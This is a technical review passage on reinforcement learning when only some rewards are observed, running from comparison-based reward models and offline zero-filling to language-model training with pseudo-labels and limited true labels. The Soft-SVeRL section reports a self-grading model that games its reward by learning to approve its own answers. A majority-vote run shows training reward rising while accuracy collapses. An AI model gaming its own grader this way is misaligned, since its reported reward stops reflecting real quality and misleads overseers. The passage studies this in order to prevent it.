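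### Results by number of labels

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, which always followed the true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to credit behaviour that usually leads to a high reward, which is the same shaping effect as in S3G.

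Answers from real people were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where real people's answers worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The results with people come from single runs, while the others are averages of five, so small differences between the two mean little.

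The Atari games were harder. The table shows how agents with simulated answers compared with agents trained on the true reward.

| Games | Result with simulated answers |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Came close eventually, but learned more slowly |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Improved a lot but never matched |
| Enduro | Learned with difficulty, as agents with the true reward also did |

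In Enduro, a driving game, agents rarely pass other cars by chance, so the true reward gives them little to learn from. Human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and agents trained on their answers beat agents trained on the true reward. On most games, agents trained on 5,500 human answers did about as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. Agents trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

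On Atari, each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%. Five hundred of the comparisons came from an untrained agent at the start of each run, and after 45 million frames the labelling rate had fallen to about a tenth of its initial value.

Cutting the number of labels further would have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

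Christiano and colleagues also varied what a label contained. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, and on the robot tasks, reaching the same result with single frames would have taken far more comparisons. People took a while to understand a very short clip, so they chose the shortest length at which judging time was roughly proportional to clip length. In another test, they trained the reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead of on comparisons. An exact total contains more information than a preference, but on the robot tasks it worked much worse, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict.

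### When to ask

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. The agents did poorly, because as they improved they reached situations that the early clips didn't cover. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced strange behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

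A bandit agent, by contrast, loses nothing by asking early, because its situation never changes. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a quarter of the robot comparisons from a random policy and the rest at a declining rate, which gave the reward model a reasonable start and some later corrections.

### Which questions to ask

The system chose its questions by training three reward models on different samples of the answers. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and asked about those on which the models disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues compared this with choosing pairs at random, using 700 simulated labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the agent perform worse. They call the rule a crude approximation and say that queries should ideally be chosen by the expected value of their information, as in active reinforcement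 learning.

As in Late Fork, reward models can disagree about rewards that have no bearing on what the agent should do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only a few moves, and two routes could be best. Both include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four.

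Their method, IDRL, turns this into a general rule. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, draws several from it and trains a policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, and asks the question whose answer should reveal most about that difference. A policy's return is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward times how often the policy visits it, so the reward of a state that both policies visit equally often doesn't affect the difference.

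Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips of behaviour, and each method was allowed 20 ratings. In the table, regret is how far a method's return falls below that of a policy trained on the true reward, without query costs.

| Method | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
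| Questions that reveal most about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Questions expected to find the highest reward | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Both of the other rules for choosing questions did slightly worse than choosing them at random. IDRL found much better policies, although its reward model wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. Its questions were first about clips near the robot's starting position, then about clips further away as the robot learned to travel further, while the other methods' questions covered the whole corridor throughout.

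On the Swimmer task, IDRL with frequent updates ran for about 40 hours, compared with two to three hours for the other methods. The extra computing time is worthwhile if the labels come from an expensive expert, and less so if they are as cheap as those of Christiano and colleagues.

Lindner and colleagues then tried a deep-learning version of their method on eight standard robot tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons of clips. On average, it learned faster than with randomly chosen questions. It was clearly better on a hopping robot and about equal on a walking one, but worse on a few tasks, including a running robot called HalfCheetah. In one task it did better when it stopped taking clips from its candidate policies. They suspect that much of the variation came from which clips were available to ask about.

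They measured performance on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, and the average scores in their chart are all below 60. With the same number of comparisons on a similar set of tasks, Christiano and colleagues had slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward. The two teams used different training algorithms and somewhat different versions of the tasks, so "nearly as good as the true reward" depends a good deal on how well the agent trained on the true reward performs.

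### Rewards that take a simulation or an experiment

In scientific design, an agent that builds molecules step by step, for example, may need a long simulation or a physical experiment to find out how good a molecule is. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes ACRL, a method that trains the agent on a neural network's predictions of these evaluations. As the agent's designs change, an active-learning component obtains new evaluations to keep the network accurate on the designs the agent currently produces.

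The paper claims that ACRL trains agents orders of magnitude faster in problems from chemistry, materials science and engineering. Such a gain could come from having a network predict most of the rewards. As a rough example, if each evaluation takes a minute, 100,000 of them take 69 days one after another. Evaluating only 1,000 takes about 17 hours, and the network predicts the other 99,000 rewards in almost no time.

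Measuring the gain in time, however, hides the risk that an agent searching for designs with a high predicted reward will tend to find those whose reward the network overestimates. The best designs therefore need a real evaluation before anyone relies on them, which is possible here because a simulation can evaluate a stored molecule at any time.

Later work has applied similar ideas to related problems. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Huang and Sun, 2025) combines semi-supervised learning with data augmentation to learn a more informative reward when almost all rewards are zero. Its agent sees every reward, so the work does not measure the effect of hiding them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's (2026) experiments with a watering robot are closer to the original problem, but they varied where the robot could see rewards and how it treated the hidden ones.

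### Why these results don't give a curve

None of these experiments varies only the observation rate p. The closest is the comparison of 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated answers on the robot tasks. But each answer there ranks two clips without revealing a reward, and the clips are not a random sample of the agent's steps, so the results can't be turned into a curve of performance against p.

Having fewer labels also affects a deep agent in several ways at once. The reward model's predictions get worse, and the agent trains on them at every step without the correction from the theory of random hiding that would make their errors average out. The worse policy then visits worse states, which changes the clips available for the next labels. In the Pong experiment with early labels, the number of labels was almost unchanged, and their timing alone hurt performance.

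The learned reward can also be better shaped than the true reward, and an agent that sees few rewards can then beat one that sees them all. On the obstacle task, the agent that saw few rewards had a success rate of 79%, compared with 36% for the one that saw them all. The gap between the two agents then combines the loss from missing labels with the gain from shaping, so the gap could be small even when the loss is large.

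A cleaner experiment would show the agent each reward with probability p, using values such as 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and keep the algorithm and the total number of steps the same. It would compare an agent that skips hidden rewards with one that replaces them with a reward model's predictions. The second agent should also train on predictions at p = 1, even though every true reward is available. Any difference from ordinary training at p = 1 comes from the reward model itself, and any further change as p falls comes from the missing rewards. The pendulum and the simulated robots need little enough computation for this. The results would still partly reflect changes in the agent's behaviour, because a policy that learns from fewer rewards also collects different experience. Removing that effect requires training on experience fixed in advance.

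## Experiments on fixed datasets labelled in part

In offline reinforcement learning, every learner trains on the same recorded states, actions and next states, so an agent's changing behaviour does not affect the training data. The experimenter provides rewards for, say, 1%, 10% or all of the records. A learner trained with every reward supplies the reference score, and any drop below it comes from the missing rewards and how a learner handles them.

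The dataset also limits what any learner can achieve. An offline learner can't try an action to check its estimate, so it tends to overrate actions that the data rarely contain and choose them. Researchers call this distribution shift. Most offline algorithms counter it by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour or by estimating doubtful values pessimistically. Reward labels can't make up for experience missing from the data. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, a learner trained on a simplified Breakout game with data from a player that moved at random. With every reward labelled, it scored 0.84, about the same as random play. With data from a player that followed an expert 30% of the time, it scored 17.8.

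### Rewards learned from marked successes

Two older studies introduced methods that later work builds on. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to do four tasks from camera images, such as putting an object into a box. Each task had a dataset of about 8,000 episodes, with a reward of 1 when the task was done and 0 otherwise. The learner received none of these rewards. For each task, it was given only a list of 181 to 371 successful episodes (2% to 5% of the data), with no indication of when in the episode the arm succeeded.

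The crudest way to use the list is to give a reward of 1 to every step of a listed episode and 0 to every other step. This worked well on the box task but did worse than imitating the listed episodes on two other tasks. Konyushkova and colleagues proposed giving 0 to the early steps of a listed episode and 1 to the later ones, then training a neural network to predict these guessed rewards from the images.

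Many of the guesses are wrong because the list holds only about one in 16 of the successes, and the other successes start out marked as failures. To correct them, the method splits the data into two halves, trains a network on each half, and uses each network to relabel the other half, repeating this several times. A network may memorise the incorrect failure labels in its own half, but it was not trained on the other half's episodes, so it has to label them by their similarity to the episodes it was trained on.

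Imitating the listed episodes reached between a third and two-thirds of the score of a learner with the true rewards. The relabelling method was consistently among the best and came close to that learner on several tasks. With enough listed episodes, it also matched a network trained on correct step-by-step labels for about an eighth as many episodes. The reward models didn't have to be very accurate to produce useful policies. These results don't show how well the methods would perform with labels on a random 2% to 5% of episodes, because only successes were labelled and a random sample would have included failures.

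### Recording zero instead

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shifted the reward scale so that the lowest possible reward was zero and gave that reward to every unlabelled step. They then ran an ordinary offline algorithm on all the data, without a reward model. In simulated locomotion, navigation and robot manipulation, they found that this improved performance, even compared with more elaborate methods that infer the missing rewards.

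Their theorem compares the learned policy with the average behaviour in the combined data, labelled and unlabelled. Two errors can make the policy worse than that behaviour. One is the reward bias:

Bias = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ (d_data − d_new) · (1 − f) · r

Here d_data and d_new are the shares of time that the recorded behaviour and the new policy spend on each state-action pair, f is the fraction of the pair's records that have a label, and r is the pair's true reward. Zero-filling therefore erases (1 − f)·r of the reward. This harms the new policy if it spends less time than the recorded behaviour on pairs whose rewards were erased. If f is the same for every pair, the sum equals (1 − f)·(old return − new return). This is negative whenever the policy has improved, so the bias does no harm, which agrees with the theory of rewards hidden at a constant rate.

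The other error, sampling error, comes from having few records of each state. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, including unlabelled ones. It also grows as 1/(1 − γ)², while the bias grows only as 1/(1 − γ), so zero-filling can help more on long tasks. However, at γ = 0.99, the condition that Yu and colleagues give for this advantage requires on the order of 10,000 times as many records per state as the labelled data contain.

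Zero-filling also works when the labelled data come from near-experts and the unlabelled data are mediocre, because the true rewards are then close to the low value filled in. It fails when there is too little unlabelled data for the larger sample to outweigh the bias. It can also fail when the unlabelled data contain the better behaviour. The learner then prefers the option with the visible rewards, as it does when some actions' rewards are easier to see than others', and it can end up earning less than the recorded behaviour did.

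Yu and colleagues reduce the bias by giving more weight to unlabelled steps whose cautiously estimated value is high, while still setting their reward to zero. This leaves fewer effective samples, but it also reduces the distribution shift by bringing the data closer to what the learned policy does. The theorem guarantees an improvement over the mixture, so adding a large amount of poor unlabelled data weakens the guarantee by lowering the performance that the policy has to exceed.

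### A lower bound as the missing reward

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fill in missing rewards with cautious predictions in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*. They apply this to deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which pulses from implanted electrodes reduce symptoms such as tremor. The device records the patient's neural signals every second, but a score for slowness of movement arrives only every 120 seconds, so fewer than 1% of steps have a reward.

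The method predicts the reward of each state and action and subtracts a margin, so that the result is below the true average reward with probability at least 1 − α. For example, if an action's visible rewards average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the filled-in value at α = 5% is about 0.51 after five visible rewards and 0.77 after 500. Like zero-filling, this underestimates actions with few labels, but the margin shrinks as labels accumulate.

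Many pessimistic methods put the margin on the Q-values and reapply it in every round of updates, so the bounds have to hold in all rounds at once. With 100 rounds and α = 5%, the standard correction doubles the margin. Zhu and colleagues put a margin only on the reward. They argue that uncertainty about where actions lead is unimportant when unlabelled data are plentiful. Their argument requires labelled data that include what the best policy does, and labelled and unlabelled data that together cover what any policy might do, which they call semi-coverage.

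Zhu and colleagues illustrate the method on a three-by-three grid with 120 labelled steps from a nearly optimal policy and unlabelled steps from random exploration. The method clearly beat using predicted rewards without a margin. A version that knew exactly where every action leads did slightly better, but its advantage shrank quickly as the unlabelled data grew. When the labelled data came from a more random policy, the margin mattered less because the labels covered most actions. The paper also reports competitive results on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and a higher total reward for patients in the brain-stimulation application.

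### Choosing which states to label

*Which Rewards Matter?* measures how much difference it makes which states are labelled when each label costs money. The researchers built datasets from a player that followed an expert half the time and otherwise moved at random. They labelled a limited share of the distinct states and recorded a reward of zero for the rest. They tested three main rules for picking states to label. The uniform rule picks at random, and the visitation rule favours states that are common in the data. The guided rule starts like the visitation rule and gradually shifts to states that lead directly to the state with the highest estimated value.

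To see how much better the choice of states to label could be, they also searched for the best set, using an evaluator that gave the true return of any trained policy. Trying every set is feasible only on tiny problems. With 50 states and 25 labels there are more than 10¹⁴ sets, which would take about 120,000 years at 2,000 evaluations a minute. Adding whichever state helps most, one at a time, takes at most 1,250 evaluations, and it did as well as the full search on all the small problems. Each evaluation is itself feedback about the reward, so this search shows what a good choice looks like but doesn't save feedback.

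The table shows average returns on three problems. In the tree problem, every step gives a reward, and 15% of moves lead somewhere other than intended. The two-room problem has a single doorway between the rooms and a reward of 1 at a goal in the far room. The cliff grid heavily penalises falling off, and a perfect path scores −13.

| Problem and choice | 10% of states | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
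| Tree, best set | 17.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Tree, guided | 8.0 | 12.8 | 16.1 | 17.2 | 17.7 |
| Tree, uniform | 5.7 | 10.3 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 17.7 |
| Two rooms, best set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two rooms, guided | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Two rooms, uniform | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Cliff, best set | −96 | −84 | −75 | −66 | −13 |
| Cliff, guided | −1,249 | −370 | −133 | −99 | −73 |
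| Cliff, uniform | −1,157 | −1,275 | −1,236 | −956 | −426 |

On the tree, labelling the best 10% of states gives 96% of the full return, about three times as much as labelling a random 10%. In the two rooms, the guided rule does much worse than random choice. The half-random player rarely got through the doorway, so a rule that follows the data labels states in the wrong room. With 50% of states labelled, choosing the first 30% at random and the next 20% by the guided rule raised the return there from 0.17 to 0.60. On a problem with a reward at every move, the same change slightly lowered the return.

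On the cliff grid, as on the pendulum task, zero is the best possible reward, because every ordinary step has a negative reward. An unlabelled stretch of cliff edge, recorded as zero, therefore looks attractive to the agent. Even with the best sets, which label the dangerous states early, returns close to −100 probably come from agents that avoid the cliff but wander until the episode ends, because unlabelled squares seem to carry no penalty. Recording the lowest reward instead, as Yu and colleagues do, would remove that attraction but make every unlabelled square look as bad as a fall.

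The best sets generally contained states that keep the agent on a good path, neighbouring states from which it can recover after a slip, and penalised states to avoid. A person who knows the task could label such states first without a search.

### Uncertain rewards on the way to good states

With zero-filling, a label on one state has no bearing on the reward of a similar one. SURE, the method in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, instead fits a reward model to the labels and fills in cautious predictions much as Zhu and colleagues do. The analysis behind it bounds the loss against the best policy:

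Loss ≤ (a term fixed by the dataset) + (2α/(1 − γ)) · √E[σ²]

Here σ is the reward model's uncertainty about a state and action, the average E is over what the best policy would visit, and α is now the width of the confidence margin. Labels can only shrink the second term, and only uncertainty along the best policy's path counts towards it. Nobody knows that path in advance, so SURE estimates it as it goes:

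1. It labels 64 steps at random and fits the reward model.
2. It trains a policy on the whole dataset with the filled-in rewards and marks the steps with the highest estimated values as targets.
3. It estimates how much the paths from each unlabelled step lead towards the targets, using the same kind of visit predictions as Parisi and colleagues' exploring agent.
4. It labels the 64 steps with the highest score, ρ · σ²/(1 + σ²), and repeats from the second step with a refitted model.

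The weight ρ combines this reachability with how common such steps are in the data, to guard against bad early value estimates. Suppose three steps have relative weights of 1, 5 and 9 and uncertainties σ² of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. Their scores are 0.47, 1.67 and 0.43, so SURE labels the second, which is fairly uncertain and fairly likely to matter.

The first tests used small problems built to fit the theory, where each reward is a weighted sum of eight known features. With 48 states and 4,096 recorded steps, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return with full labels, and uniform sampling needed 132. The exact calculation that SURE approximates also needed 12. A reward with only eight unknown weights can be estimated from few labels, however many steps the dataset has.

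The next experiments used two mazes and HalfCheetah, a running robot, where a network has to learn the features. All the methods used the same reward model and offline learner and differed only in which steps they labelled. One rival was an offline version of IDRL, which chooses labels to learn how promising policies differ. The table gives the percentage of states that each method had to label to reach a given share of the return achieved with full labels.

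| Task and target | SURE | Reachability only | Uncertainty only | IDRL | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, 80% | 0.06 | 0.16 | 2.12 | 0.40 | 2.38 |
| Large maze, 90% | 0.09 | 2.10 | 2.52 | 0.62 | 2.70 |
| Large maze, 95% | 0.15 | 2.51 | 2.79 | 0.64 | 2.88 |
| HalfCheetah, 80% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| HalfCheetah, 90% | 0.45 | 2.49 | 0.59 | 2.22 | 2.65 |
| HalfCheetah, 95% | 0.71 | 4.10 | 2.49 | 6.18 | 7.06 |

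SURE used 10 to 19 times fewer labels than uniform sampling at the 95% level on these two tasks, and 11 times fewer on the medium-sized maze. Removing either half of the score made results worse, and which half mattered more depended on the task. Reachability alone worked well for getting a maze policy to 80%, but uncertainty alone did better on HalfCheetah. The guided rule from the earlier work stayed close to uniform sampling in most of these tests, probably because it goes only one step back from a valuable state.

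SURE still reached 90% of the full return with 4 to 14 times fewer labels than uniform sampling when two other offline algorithms replaced the original. It takes more computing, because it trains a new policy after every 64 labels. On the medium maze, reaching the 95% level takes roughly 4,000 labels, which means about 60 rounds of training. The extra computing is worthwhile when a person supplies the labels, but not when a program can produce them with little computing.

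### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

Some of these curves rise gradually and others jump, depending on how rewards are distributed in the task. The curves rise gradually for the four simplified Atari games in *Which Rewards Matter?*. The table shows scores with the guided rule.

| Game | 15% of states | 30% | 45% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 42.3 | 54.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
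| Breakout | 7.1 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| Seaquest | 7.3 | 14.4 | 19.8 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| Asterix | 7.4 | 16.2 | 24.0 | 30.2 | 34.9 |

Freeway and Breakout level off at around 45%, while Seaquest and Asterix are still improving at 90%.

The uniform curve for the two rooms also looks smooth, but it averages runs that either succeed or fail. The standard errors exactly match those of 100 runs that each score 0 or 1. The averages are also close to 19%, 51%, 75%, 91% and 99%, which are the chances that a random choice of states includes at least one of two particular states. That would fit a goal in a corner, which the agent can enter from two cells. A run would then fail until it labels one of those cells, and succeed after that.

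In the large maze, random labelling seems to produce a similar jump. Going from 80% to 95% of the full return took only a fifth more labels there, but about 20 times as many on HalfCheetah. If the shortfall shrank in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of labels, as the labelling term does in SURE's theory under ideal selection, cutting it from 20% to 5% would take 16 times as many labels. HalfCheetah is close to that pattern and the maze is far from it. For a task like HalfCheetah, a small random sample gives a decent policy, but gaining the last few percent of the return takes many more labels. For a task with one distant goal, a sample that is slightly too small can be nearly worthless, and choosing well what to label saves the most labels.

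Breakout needs labels on 45% of its data and the mazes on only fractions of a percent, partly because a reward model spreads each label over similar states and zero-filling doesn't. The datasets also differ in size, so a smaller percentage can mean more labels. The large maze has about four million recorded steps, so SURE's 0.15% there is about 6,000 labels, whereas its 0.71% on HalfCheetah, with 200,000 steps, is about 1,400. Within Breakout, the score followed the number of labelled states more closely than the percentage. When the recorded player followed the expert 30% of the time, the data held 26,255 distinct states, and labelling 15% of them gave a score of 16.3. When it followed the expert half the time, the data held 13,731 states, and labelling 15% gave only 7.1. Labelling 30% of that smaller set, about 4,100 states and so nearly as many as in the first case, gave 14.1.

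## Language models trained with true labels for only some questions

Unlike the learners in the last section, which trained on recorded behaviour, a language model in training produces its own answers. It receives a question, writes an answer and earns one reward. The whole answer counts as a single action, so the problem is a contextual bandit with an enormous number of arms.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer to a question with the known correct answer, called the label, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If a question has no label, the program cannot compute a reward for any of the model's answers to it.

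### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

GRPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training, samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one relative to the others. If r is an answer's reward, its score, called the advantage, is

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answer more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move any token's probability. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

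This scoring changes what the standard remedies for missing rewards do. Recording zeros for an unlabelled question gives all its answers the same reward, so their advantages are zero, which has the same effect as skipping the question. Multiplying the visible rewards by 1/p has no effect. At p = 0.2 the rewards in the example become 5, 0, 0 and 0, but dividing by the standard deviation still gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. To have an effect, a weight has to multiply the advantage instead.

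Filling in missing rewards with zero does harm when individual answers within a group are missing theirs. If the first two answers are right but the second one's reward is missing, the recorded zero gives the second answer an advantage of −0.58 instead of +1, so training discourages a correct answer.

An unlabelled question also gives the model less to learn from than an unlabelled step in the corridor. The step still shows the agent which cell leads to which, but the question yields only the model's own answers.

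### The model's majority answer as a label

A common way to use those answers is to treat the most frequent one as correct and train on it as a pseudo-label. The best-known method that does this is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which works when the model's most common answer is usually right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions where the most common answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

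When the majority answer is wrong, answers that match it earn a reward of 1 and correct answers earn 0, so the update makes the wrong answer more frequent and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only identifies the model's most common answer more precisely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a set of competition problems for which almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong. The share of answers that agreed with the majority approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

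GRPO's scoring makes this worse, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out. If a fraction f of the answers match the most common one, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), so weaker agreement gives each matching answer a stronger push. With eight answers, each matching answer gets 0.58 if six agree and 1.73 if only two do. The paper proposes giving no positive reward unless the most common answer has a large enough share and a clear lead over the second.

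In an experiment in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), majority voting led the model Qwen3-1.7B-Base to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. Anyone monitoring only the training reward would have thought the run was going well.

Wrong pseudo-labels don't always cause this much damage. Wilson and Huang (2026) observe in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that all questions share the same network, so a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Errors that push the network in different directions largely cancel within a batch, and only errors with a common direction add up. On five models, the errors from majority voting were no more aligned than those from random rewards, and the update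 from majority voting pointed the same way as the update from true labels, to within measurement error. Training on true labels still gave better results in the end. This account fits the collapse to "1", where every wrong label pushed towards the same answer.

### Buying labels for a fifth of the questions

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied what a limited number of true labels can add. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 17,400 maths problems. Each model went through the problems twice, writing eight answers to each problem each time. The budget allowed true labels on 20% of these visits, or about 7,000 labels.

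They first compared training with true labels, with pseudo-labels, and with pseudo-labels after removing the wrong ones. With pseudo-labels, performance improved for a while and then fell rapidly, and the accuracy of the pseudo-labels had already been falling before the drop. Training stayed stable with the wrong ones removed, which indicates that they were the main cause of the collapse, though removing them requires knowing the true answers.

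Next they looked for the questions on which a true label would help most. Their measure, the corrective advantage gap, is the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed with the true label and one with the pseudo-label:

Gap = √(Σ (A_true − A_pseudo)²)

In one example, the model's eight answers were 3, 4, none, 4, 10, none, 6 and 3, and the correct answer was 6. The answers 3 and 4 tied with two votes each, and 3 became the pseudo-label. Under the pseudo-label, the two answers of 3 each get a normalized reward of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Under the true label, the 6 gets 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of rewards is 4.41.

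If the majority is right, the gap is zero and a label would change nothing. If none of the eight answers is right, the gap is 2.83 because the true advantages are all zero, and a label only prevents a bad update. The gap is largest, at 5.66, when five answers share the same mistake and the other three are right, because the pseudo-label then pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. The best questions to label are therefore those the model usually, but not always, gets wrong.

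Computing the gap requires the true label, so in practice the learner has to predict it before paying. Their method, CARE, does this for each batch of 64 questions:

1. One small network estimates the probability that each majority answer is right. It uses signals such as how the votes are spread, how long the answers are and the model's internal activations.
2. The quarter of the questions with the highest estimates (a tenth for the 1.7B model) keep their pseudo-labels. CARE multiplies their advantages by the estimated probability, so doubtful ones count for less.
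3. For the other questions, a second network predicts how many of the minority answers are right, which gives an expected gap. The questions with the largest expected gaps get true labels, up to the budget.
4. CARE discards the remaining questions, which are more than half the batch, and both networks then train on the new labels.

The table shows average scores on six sets of maths problems, and on logic puzzles in which the model trained on 4,500 puzzles.

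| Labels used in training | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Maths, 8B | Logic, 1.7B | Logic, 4B | Logic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| Pseudo-labels only (TTRL) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 3.6 | 26.3 | 9.4 |
| True for a random 20%, pseudo for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 6.4 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| True for the 20% with the largest actual gap, pseudo for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 14.7 | 71.4 | 82.9 |
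| CARE, true for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| True for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 20.9 | 90.2 | 92.7 |

On maths, CARE achieved 85% to 95% of the improvement from full labelling. True labels for a random 20% of questions added almost nothing to pseudo-labels, probably because the other 80% still included the wrong majority answers that cause the collapse. Labelling the questions on which the model seemed least certain was no better on maths, probably in part because many of those questions are too hard for any of the eight answers to be right.

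CARE beat even the rule that used the actual gaps, because CARE discarded doubtful pseudo-labels while that rule kept all the remaining ones. With every other way of choosing labels, training on the labelled questions alone worked better than adding pseudo-labels for the rest. Skipping an unlabelled question is therefore a better default than guessing its label. But CARE did worse without its most trusted pseudo-labels, so good guesses do help.

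When Wang, Lu and colleagues varied the budget on the 1.7B maths model, CARE matched full labelling with 40% of the labels and slightly exceeded it with 80%. Small differences mean little, because three of the six test sets, which make up half of the average, have only 30 problems each. CARE requests true labels only for questions whose pseudo-labels it rates as unreliable, so it never checks the pseudo-labels it keeps. The labels must also be supplied during training, after the model has answered, which is easy when the answers are already on file and harder when an expert has to work them out.

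*Range-GRPO* (2026) scores the unlabelled answers with another model and uses a small labelled set to check how far those scores can be trusted. Each unlabelled answer then gets a range of possible rewards instead of a single guess.

### Models that grade their own answers

A model can also judge its own answers one by one. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and avoiding a certain word. Another model turned each instruction into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that the model, grading its own answer, marked as satisfied. The paper evaluated the method on IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check exactly, where the 7-billion-parameter starting model scored 73.9%.

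When the model graded itself with the same parameters it was training, its score fell to 55.1% within 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". An ordinary grader is fixed, so the model can raise its reward only by writing answers that the grader prefers. If the model is also the grader, an update can raise the reward by making it more likely to say yes when grading, and the objective does not favour better answers over easier grading.

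A comparison in the same paper separates this effect from poor grading. When a frozen copy of the starting model did the grading, training neither helped nor hurt, and the score after 200 steps was 73.8%. The frozen grader was too weak to improve the model, but it couldn't become more lenient during training.

To stabilise self-grading, Dash and colleagues asked the model for several verdicts on each item and trained its grading on examples with known correct verdicts and on its own most consistent verdicts. They also penalised yes votes on answers that had failed some part of the checklist. With these changes, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. A separate, stronger grader brought the model to 84.2% or 85.0%, depending on its size, and exact rule checks brought it to 88.9%, but those runs lasted 500 steps. The true labels in this setup are verdicts on a fixed set of examples, which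 keep the grading accurate but don't cover the answers the model grades in training.

### Training on one labelled problem

The studies that use the fewest labels train on a handful of problems, repeated many times. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

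The program computed many rewards from the single label. Each training step sampled 1,024 answers to the problem, and the runs lasted up to 2,000 steps, so the program checked up to two million answers against that label. Checking takes almost no computation when it means comparing two numbers, but if a person had to read every answer, using a single label would no longer save work.

Finding the problem also took labels, because Wang, Yang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 problems and picked ones on which the model's accuracy had varied most. The choice was usually not critical, though, since most of the problems they tried individually raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The two clear exceptions were a problem with a wrong label and one too hard for the model, and the model almost never earned a reward on either.

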